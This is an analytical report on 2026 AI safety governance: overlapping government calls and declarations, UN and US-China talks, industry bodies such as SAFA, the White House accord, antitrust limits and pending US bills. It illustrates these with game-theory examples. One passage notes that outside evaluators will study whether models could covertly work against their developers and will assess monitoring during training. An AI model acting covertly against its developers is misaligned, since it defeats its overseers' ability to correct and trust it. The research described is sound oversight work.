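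The Paris signatories rely on outside evaluators and published results for verification. They agreed only to study a new mechanism for international cooperation, and the commitments that ABC Color lists include no capability threshold. The French communiqué also contained no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Neither text is legally binding, but the Paris Call has the practical advantage that some of the companies that would have to undergo the tests, including OpenAI, have signed it. In a year's time, a customer or journalist can ask OpenAI which outside experts it has given access. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit reported on the launch, so nobody can hold them to the text in the same way.

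### Who signed what

The September call had 22 signatures from 20 states and the European Commission, though DCNews counted 22 states. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. More governments joined later. Before a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, put the total at 32 states plus the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

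The Paris Call began with six states, ten companies and four civil-society organisations. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Two weeks later, Gill counted 17 states and ten developers. At the Barbados summit, Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The counts of states and leaders could both be right, since one country's president and prime minister may both have signed.

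Japan was not among the first six signatories, although Global News listed it as an endorser, possibly because its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the Paris meeting. The leaders of Britain and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but their countries were not among the first six either. According to Libnanews, Takaichi supported more exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

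The table shows who signed each text at its launch.

| Signed | States |
|---|---|
| September call only | Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye |
| September call and Paris Call | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| September call and San Francisco Declaration | Australia, Singapore, the UAE |
| Paris Call only | France |
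| San Francisco Declaration only | India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, the UK, the US |

No state signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration, so none of the 28 states signed all three, although later signatures may have changed that.

The European Union didn't act as a bloc on either call. Eight of its 27 members signed in September and three in November. The Commission's president signed the first text, but no EU official was listed as a participant in Paris, and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* raised the question of whether France was bypassing the EU. Members can sign voluntary texts separately because doing so doesn't change their duties under the AI Act. But a developer could learn little from the lists about what governments across the European market want.

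### Does belonging to several groups matter?

Overlapping memberships do no harm as long as the groups' demands are compatible. If a state gets a net 12 from the chip coalition, as in the earlier example, and 5 from a bloc that insists on independent tests, it will join both and get 17. If Washington makes it choose, it will stay in the chip coalition unless the other bloc can make membership worth at least 7 more. The State Department's draft letter on "duplicative initiatives" could force this choice on Australia, Singapore and the UAE. The UAE has the most commitments to reconcile, because it also belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

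A state in two groups can also carry ideas from one to the other. The best example so far is the evaluation network, whose work the Paris signatories promised to build on. Two of them, Canada and France, are members of the network. The promise could bring the network's methods to Norway and Bahrain, which are not members and had no part in writing them. The Paris Call also includes several things the September signatories had asked for, such as access for outside evaluators and shared incident reports. Five governments signed both texts at launch, but the ideas may have reached Paris another way, since the EU's Code of Practice already included independent evaluators and most of the companies in Paris knew it well.

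Overlapping membership had less effect in San Francisco, where the three governments that had signed the September call accepted a declaration that did not include tests. It is fairly easy to get a group to borrow a method for something it already does, but much harder to add model testing to the agenda of a meeting about minerals and ports.

### What developing countries want from the UN

The widest group is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN members and first met in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly created it in 2025 along with the scientific panel and limited both to civilian uses of AI. The dialogue ends with a summary written by its co-chairs, so a government can speak there without having to agree to anything.

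UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never contributed to a debate on AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. He presumably meant specialised talks, since many more countries than that have voted on AI in the General Assembly. The figure is plausible on that reading, because a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

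Many of these newcomers negotiate through the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries. Its members have mainly asked for training, finance, access to technology and an equal say in the rules. BRICS leaders took a similar position in a July 2025 statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro, calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and supporting open-source cooperation. These demands are compatible with safety testing, but a country whose hospitals have no AI systems has less reason to use its influence to shape how such systems are tested in California.

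Some members of the G77 and BRICS also belong to the other coalitions. Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE are in the G77 and signed the September call at launch. India, which is in both the G77 and BRICS, signed the San Francisco Declaration. A common G77 position on testing would have to suit all of these countries, which is probably one reason the group's positions focus on money and access.

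China presents itself as an ally of developing countries. It says that AI governance should run through the UN and include helping poorer countries use AI. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. By August 2026, the US State Department took it seriously enough to draft its letter warning Pax Silica partners about rival initiatives.

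Rival offers of Chinese training and American chips should help other states as long as they are free to accept both, as with the two competing powers in the earlier example. The American letter would remove that freedom. China's organisation could create a similar problem if it tied its benefits to Chinese testing standards, because a developer might then have to pass two unrelated tests to sell in the same region.

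At the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, Guterres tried to connect access with safety. He and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked UN members to spend no more than a year developing a common framework for managing AI risks, which would bring together tests, standards and incident reports. Gill said the framework would be a structure that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted comparable assessments and common terms without a single model for every country.

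The summit's closing statement was a political appeal. Guterres is also seeking about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help countries build AI capacity, but Berliner Zeitung notes that the statement named no donors. The newspaper found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

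### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have mostly dealt with each other directly on AI. Their governments held their first meeting on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered no other weapons and gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance.

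Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, a few days after Stubb and Støre launched their call. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel could be useful in an emergency. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether the US government had ordered it. American officials could answer without agreeing to any standard for testing agents.

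The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and signed a peace declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. Head Topics called the declaration symbolic and reported no arms control deal. Around the time of the summit, American and Chinese officials discussed how to test advanced models, but recognising each other's results would be a much bigger step. Each country would also worry that a shared test on cyberattacks or weapons would reveal what its own models could do.

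The Trump administration has been much less willing to discuss such matters in larger groups. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States signed the summit's main statement anyway. Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, took this as a sign that the statement required little of AI companies. The United States can therefore be persuaded to sign a voluntary text, but winning its support for the institution proposed in the September call would be much harder.

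The great powers' interest in talks on military AI has similarly declined. At the first REAIM summit on responsible AI in the military domain, held in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported a more detailed blueprint. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither power was among them. As the texts became more specific, the group of signatories came to resemble the middle-power groups on civilian AI. The change of government in Washington may explain the American refusal better than the wording does.

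### Should middle powers put conditions on their markets?

Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. One way for governments to gain more say is to set conditions on access to their markets. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before selling in signatories' markets.

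This condition would be weak on its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have already agreed to the principles, so they could keep selling without changing anything. The condition would mainly affect companies that have not agreed, such as Google, Meta and the large Chinese developers, and they could meet it just by signing. A government that wants tests has to make sales conditional on the test results.

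Mottley proposed that Barbados make an off-switch a condition of buying AI systems, and that AI companies pay if one of their agents hacks a Barbadian bank. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large developer could do without its business. Fifty small governments with the same clause in their contracts would be harder to ignore, and they would not need a treaty or a new law on the private market.

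Some evidence suggests that developers respond more readily to a large market with legal duties than to an invitation. Google signed the EU's Code of Practice but did not sign the Paris Call at its launch. Signing the Code helped Google with a regulator, and it faced few consequences for refusing the Paris Call. This is only one company, though, and Meta refused both.

The main danger for a bloc that insists on independent testing is that developers, or Washington, might cut off its access to the best models. Suppose the bloc gains 15 units of value if developers accept the tests and loses 45 if it is cut off. If p is the chance of a cut-off, insisting is worthwhile when 15(1 − p) is greater than 45p, which is when p is below 25%. A bloc that relies heavily on American models should therefore insist only if it is fairly sure that the other side won't retaliate.

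In June, a US order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Washington later lifted its controls on Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 restricted to approved partners on strict terms, according to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*. The order wasn't a response to anyone's testing rules, but it showed other governments that the US can cut off access quickly, even when doing so hurts an American company.

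The strongest evidence for this strategy would be a developer that had refused outside evaluation accepting it to keep selling to a group of states outside the EU. If the developer withdrew and members started asking for exemptions, that would be strong evidence against the strategy. A developer signing another declaration would be little evidence either way.

### Building capacity first

Other writers argue that middle powers are too dependent to make demands and should first reduce that dependence. According to a memo described by Uppsala University (2026), these countries can either adopt foreign AI and risk losing access to it, or limit their use and fall behind economically and militarily. The memo's alternative is for medium-sized economies to pool computing power, energy, talent and data and build frontier models together.

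The *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that existing and planned computing capacity, mostly in Europe, would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes people who grew up in Canada or India and now work in California. The plan depends on the hope that an inspiring project would persuade many of them to move.

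The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* calls a state-backed attempt to catch up with American frontier models doomed. It cites the well over $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised, and the example of Quaero, a search engine that France and Germany announced in 2005 as a rival to Google. The Economist has the stronger argument on cost, because the *Blueprint* itself says that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment than the countries have planned, and the leading companies' spending has since grown.

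The Economist recommends a cheaper kind of independence, in which countries have local data centres and can switch to open-weight models if they lose access to the best models. The UN's scientific panel reached a similar view in a brief published the day before the Bridgetown summit. It said countries could adapt open models with rented computing power and local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel thinks that well-governed data is the most reusable investment but currently attracts the least money.

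A fallback like this would also help the bloc set conditions on market access. In the example above, suppose local data centres and open models reduced the loss a cut-off would cause from 45 to 15. Insisting on independent tests would then be worthwhile as long as the chance of a cut-off was below 50%, instead of 25%. The fallback would only need to be good enough to make losing access to a frontier model bearable, so the bloc wouldn't need a frontier model of its own.

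Capacity takes time to build, however. The Economist puts the average wait for a grid connection at two years in the United States, three in Britain and India, and three and a half in South Korea and Germany. Most new data centres would also need American-designed chips, so their owners would depend on the export rules described earlier. Installed chips are harder to take away than online access to a model, though.

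The supply of good open models is uncertain too. Business Standard cites reports that China's commerce ministry met technology companies to discuss restricting exports of their best models. Beijing can't recall weights already downloaded, but a fallback that gets no new versions will become less useful.

Many countries would need much more basic things before a data centre. According to World Bank figures cited by Gill, high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. A government without such a team may not notice that an AI agent has broken into its systems, let alone report it. Countries also need evaluators who speak their languages. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN panel, said that models did much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, and a developer testing mainly in English would miss many of these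 failures.

Governments could test the value of a fallback. A health ministry could run its office work on open models in a domestic data centre for a month and measure the delays and mistakes. If the work suffered little, the ministry could bargain with much more confidence. The case for building capacity would also improve if states with strong evaluation institutes got earlier access to models than similar states without them. If the best closed models became so much better that open ones couldn't do the same work, the money for capacity might be better spent on joint purchasing.

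### Starting with the two leaders

A third group would start with the US and China, because their companies build the most capable models and an agreement between two governments is easier to reach than one among 193. Stubb himself said that guardrails would be in both countries' interest. The Economist says the two should ideally agree on rules for releasing new models, but that there may be too little time. It reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects the rest of the world to join an American system if the US acts alone. That would be an example of Gruber's go-it-alone power.

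Lack of trust is probably a bigger obstacle for the United States and China than conflicting interests. Suppose each gets 8 if both test thoroughly before release, and 4 if neither does. If only one tests, it gets 0 because it falls behind, while the other gets 6. Each would prefer to test if it knew the other would. A government that thinks the other will test with probability p expects 8p from testing and 6p + 4(1 − p) from not testing, so it should test only if p is above two-thirds.

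An incident channel could raise that probability a little by letting each side explain suspicious events, but reliable inspection would raise it much more. Middle powers might help provide that inspection. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to let each other's inspectors examine a model, but both might accept evaluators from a third country such as Singapore. Those evaluators would need considerable skill, which is another reason to invest in testing capacity.

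The United States and China could reach an agreement that mainly suits themselves. They might agree to keep dangerous cyber tools from everyone else, then sell a weaker product abroad on whatever terms they liked. Other states would benefit from fewer attacks but would have no say in which tests counted or what the evaluators reported. The agreement could also fail to cover those states' needs, such as testing in Kiswahili.

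If the United States and China agreed on a shared test method, or even on one capability that both would test for before release, that would be strong evidence for starting with them. So would a prompt report through the incident channel after a serious failure. Experience with earlier channels gives some reason to doubt that such a report would come. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

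## When AI companies negotiate as a group

Competing AI companies have a trust problem much like the one between the United States and China. A company might accept slower and more expensive testing if it knew that its rivals would do the same, but it would benefit more if its rivals did the testing and it did not. Since 2023, the largest American developers have tried to deal with this problem through a shared forum, a planned standards body and an agreement with the White House.

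### Why companies agree, and why they might cheat

Like CAISI in the evaluation network, a group of companies that arrives with a finished draft has an advantage over governments that have yet to write one. Companies that agree early can propose what counts as a frontier model, which tests it must pass and who may run them. They also save money by building tests together. If three companies split the cost of a good set of tests for biological risks equally, each pays a third of what it would pay alone. And if every company has to run the same tests, a rival can no longer release its model earlier by skipping them.

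But each company would also like to be that rival. The table shows what two developers, A and B, might earn from each new model, with A's earnings first.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A cuts testing short | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B tests fully, A earns 8 by cutting its own testing short, compared with 6 by testing fully. If B cuts its testing short, A earns 3 by doing the same, compared with 1 by testing fully. B faces the same choice, so both cut testing short and earn 3, although both would prefer 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example of the United States and China, each government wanted to test once it was sure the other would. Here that assurance isn't enough, because each company earns more by cutting its testing short even when the other tests fully.

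Developers release models often, so they can punish cheating later. Suppose each of two companies would permanently stop full testing if it caught the other cheating. A cheater then earns 8 once and 3 in every later round, while a company earns 6 in every round if both stay honest. If p is the chance of another round, the expected total is 6/(1 − p) for honesty and 8 + 3p/(1 − p) for cheating. The two are equal when p is 0.4, and cheating earns more when p is lower. A company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead may think p is much lower than 0.4.

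As with governments that skip tests, punishment works only if someone is likely to notice the cheating. Outside evaluators could make that more likely. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding them inside AI companies. As Holland & Knight describe the plan, an organisation such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get lasting, employee-like access to a company's systems and training, and would report incidents as they happened. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.

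Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom US regulators station inside large banks. But a developer can end an evaluator's contract, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors because they work for the government.

OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models, including unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

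Rival companies could also test each other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025, but only on models that were already public. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has proposed that competitors test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A competitor has a strong reason to look for faults, but it would also learn what the other company was about to sell.

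### From the Frontier Model Forum to SAFA

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum pays for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for members to share information. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, so it is hard to tell how much the members share.

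The idea for a stronger body came from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 he proposed a US-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The new organisation would test the most powerful models before release, and the industry would pay most of the cost. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

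OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Amodei's essay. OpenAI's statement is the firmest evidence that the project exists. The name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and other outlets have largely repeated those details.

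The fullest account of the planned functions is by 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice
- accredit outside auditors

The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already tests models for the US government, but some in the group doubt that it has the resources for the testing that frontier models now need. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports also don't explain how SAFA would enforce its rules.

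That gap matters because FINRA, though a private body funded by its members' fees, has legal backing. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, whereas a developer that left SAFA could keep selling models. SAFA would therefore copy FINRA's private funding and rule-writing without the legal compulsion behind them.

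Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight. 李 reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body but dropped it after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

Meta and many open-source developers would be outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the older forum but are not among SAFA's three founders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

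SAFA's choice of staff could create a conflict of interest. 李 lists METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, but cautions that the group had not yet approached everyone on the list. If she took the post, she would advise a body that accredits auditors while her own organisation sought audit work from that body's members.

The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, none of the three appeared to have announced a launch.

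### How rivalry shapes alliances

Standards have divided industries before. In 1988, computer makers split over UNIX, an operating system with several incompatible versions. AT&T, which owned UNIX, had begun to work closely with Sun Microsystems. IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and others feared falling behind and founded the Open Software Foundation. AT&T, Sun and their allies responded by forming UNIX International.

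In *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995), Robert Axelrod, Will Mitchell and colleagues tried to predict which side each of nine companies would join. They assumed that a company prefers a large alliance, because that alliance's standard is more likely to win, but dislikes sharing it with rivals, especially close ones, who would use the same standard to compete for the same customers. A company's score for an alliance therefore rose with the size of the other members and fell with the size of any rivals among them.

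Nine companies can divide between two sides in 256 ways. Axelrod and colleagues looked for divisions in which no company could raise its score by switching. The theory approximated the real alliances well, and its predictions changed little over a wide range of assumptions about how much rivalry matters. However, this is a single case, and the researchers already knew the outcome.

Rivalry can outweigh size when a company chooses which alliance to join. Suppose one alliance contains a close rival of size 6 and unrelated companies with a total size of 4, while another contains only unrelated companies with a total size of 3. If a close rival counts as minus half its size, the first alliance scores 4 − 3 = 1 and the second scores 3. The company joins the second, although the first is more than three times as large.

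By this reasoning Google, OpenAI and Anthropic should avoid allying with each other, since they sell similar products to the same customers. They are working together anyway, probably because safety standards serve a different purpose. The UNIX companies wanted compatible software that would help them win sales. An AI developer that fears being undercut has a reason to join with its closest rival, because it wants that rival to run the same tests.

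The theory fits the companies outside SAFA better. Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer and benefits when there are many developers. Meta has released many models with open weights, so rules designed around closed models could burden it more. According to Goryachev's personal blog, Nvidia, Microsoft and 38 other companies formed an Open Secure AI Alliance in late July 2026, with security standards that its members define. A blog post is weak evidence, but if it is right, two groups were writing standards before either had finished one.

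### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into computer systems.
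- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but they didn't choose a common auditor or test method. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

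On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines for the accord, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. AI Central, a newsletter, had criticised the accord for having no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. The accord now has deadlines, and journalists can ask each of the six companies after 31 December who its auditor is, but a company that misses a deadline still faces no penalty.

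AI Central also argues that every signatory already had such controls and that the accord demanded less than any of them had asked for in public. The first claim is too strong for at least OpenAI, which linked its new agreements with outside evaluators to the accord. OpenAI also had other reasons to sign those agreements, including the Hugging Face break-in and a lawsuit from California. The second claim is wrong about Meta, since Zuckerberg had argued that developers already had good reasons to move at a safe pace. The accord did demand less than some other signatories had wanted.

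| Subject | What company leaders had proposed | What the accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators with lasting, employee-like access (Amodei) | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no set level of access |
| Testing before release | A shared body that tests the most powerful models (Hassabis) | Each company monitors its own |
| Dangerous capabilities | Agreed checkpoints, with safety certificates before further development (Amodei) | Monitoring, with no common checkpoint |
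| Pace | Limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI (Amodei) | Nothing |

One explanation is that the text was weaker because the group was wider. If every company must agree, the least willing one sets the limit. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, and three companies would accept at most 8, 7 and 7. They can agree on a text as strict as 7. If three more companies join that would accept at most 5, 3 and 3, the limit falls to 3. Zuckerberg and Huang, who both signed, had already opposed new AI regulation.

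Which companies take part seems to matter more than how many. Ten companies signed the Paris Call, which was more specific about outside experts and about what developers should publish, but neither Meta nor Nvidia was among them.

The host also mattered. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and his administration had already failed to agree on the federal body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. Those three might have got no stronger text from the White House if they had negotiated without the other companies. In return for the weaker text, Meta, which SAFA would at first leave out, has promised to hire an outside auditor.

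### What antitrust law allows

In the United States, agreements between competitors are subject to the Sherman Act, whose first section bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts mostly use one of two tests. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

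Cooperation on safety is usually legal if the companies keep prices, customers and release plans out of it. They can share test methods, warn each other about security flaws and pay for research together. They can also lobby jointly for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, because the courts protect petitions to the government.

An agreement to slow down carries much more antitrust risk because it limits output. According to Holland & Knight, an agreement worded as a joint slowdown of capability development invites per se treatment, while companies are in a far better position if they agree to invest in safety research together and each set their own timetable.

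A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, since engineers who competed on price might design dangerous structures. The court rejected the argument and said, in effect, that a group can't defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition is harmful. If AI companies agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe, their defense would sound similar.

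Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead assesses four versions of the idea.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | High, probably illegal per se |
| Each company promises a shared auditor that it will pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere | Serious, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
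| A law requires the pause | None for companies that obey it |

OpenAI's charter shows how a company could move from the first row to the second. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it, which would make the assistance an agreement between competitors.

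The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial protection from antitrust liability. Courts judge joint research ventures and standards bodies by the rule of reason, and those that notify the authorities in time pay a successful plaintiff only its actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. This protection covers a standards body but not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, the body must be open, balance different interests, hear appeals and work by consensus. A SAFA that three companies ran for themselves might not qualify, which gives them a legal reason to let others in.

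Official guidance used to give companies more reassurance about joint research. Under guidelines from 2000, the agencies would normally accept a joint research venture if at least three independent efforts could do closely similar research, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps have cited Meta, xAI and Microsoft as the three independent efforts. If all six signatories of the accord started a joint research venture, it would be harder to find three comparable efforts outside it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2024, and ITIF wants the research provision restored.

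In his essay, Amodei asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver for some kinds of coordination. Fladgate quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, which could look like "moat digging".

The White House's advice that the companies agree among themselves doesn't protect them either. In 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that tacit approval gave no immunity. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a plan, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue.

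### Can smaller developers afford the rules?

Ferguson's suspicion overlaps with an older objection to industry standards, that large companies write rules they can afford to follow and their competitors can't. AI Central applies this objection to the accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as suggesting that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law. The largest developers already have safety teams and board committees, while a smaller company would have to build them.

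There is little direct evidence on what frontier safety duties cost. A 2021 study for the European Commission, by Andrea Renda and colleagues, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI. The higher figure is 6.6% of annual sales for a company that sells €5 million a year, and less than 0.01% for one that sells €5 billion. Testing a frontier model probably costs much more than setting up such a system, but it should also take a larger share of a small developer's sales, since the price of a test doesn't fall because the developer is small.

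Privacy law offers some evidence about the effect on competition. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied websites just after the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018. The sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. These are short-run results from a law that Google and its peers didn't write. They show that costly rules can favour large companies, but not that AI developers intend this.

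Supporters of the rules reply that a size threshold can spare small companies. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up with sales of €5 million would have no duties under it. This answers most of the objection about cost, at least as long as customers don't demand the same certificates from exempt companies.

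A size threshold is less helpful to open-weight developers, because some are large enough to be covered and some duties don't suit their products. However much they spend, they can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer or switch it off there. But anyone can test an open model without requesting access, so checks before release should cost these companies less. A fair standard could set the same pre-release requirements for open and closed developers, and use other protections for open models after release. A group of companies that sell closed models has less reason to develop those protections.

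Excluding competitors can also be illegal. In 1980, steel companies recruited 230 people to attend a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American governments adopt as law. The recruits voted against a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let it keep the damages it had won from Allied Tube, the largest steel producer involved. If SAFA's founders outvoted open-weight developers for commercial reasons, those developers could cite that case.

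### How pending laws change the incentive to stay together

Congress now has three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and the government could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
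| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without government approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The threat of a law gives companies a reason to offer an alternative. Suppose a law would cost each developer 10, and a credible industry standard would cut the chance of it passing from 50% to 25%. The standard then saves each developer 2.5 on average. If following it costs a member 2, the member still comes out ahead by 0.5, but a company that doesn't join keeps the full 2.5.

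A member might therefore leave. If its departure raised the chance of a law only to 30%, it would lose 0.5 and save 2. If the group would collapse without it, the chance would go back to 50%, and it would do better to stay. SAFA would probably collapse if any one of its three founders left. Six signatories of a looser accord have less reason to think any one of them is essential.

Once a law looks certain, companies can no longer prevent it by agreeing on a joint standard, so each has more reason to lobby for the version that suits it best. Anthropic is already doing this with a draft bill that would override some state laws, whereas the three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model could soon cause a disaster, defined as damage above $1 billion or more than 50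 people dead or seriously hurt. Anthropic circulated the draft under its own name, so the companies working together on SAFA do not seem to be keeping to a common position in Congress.

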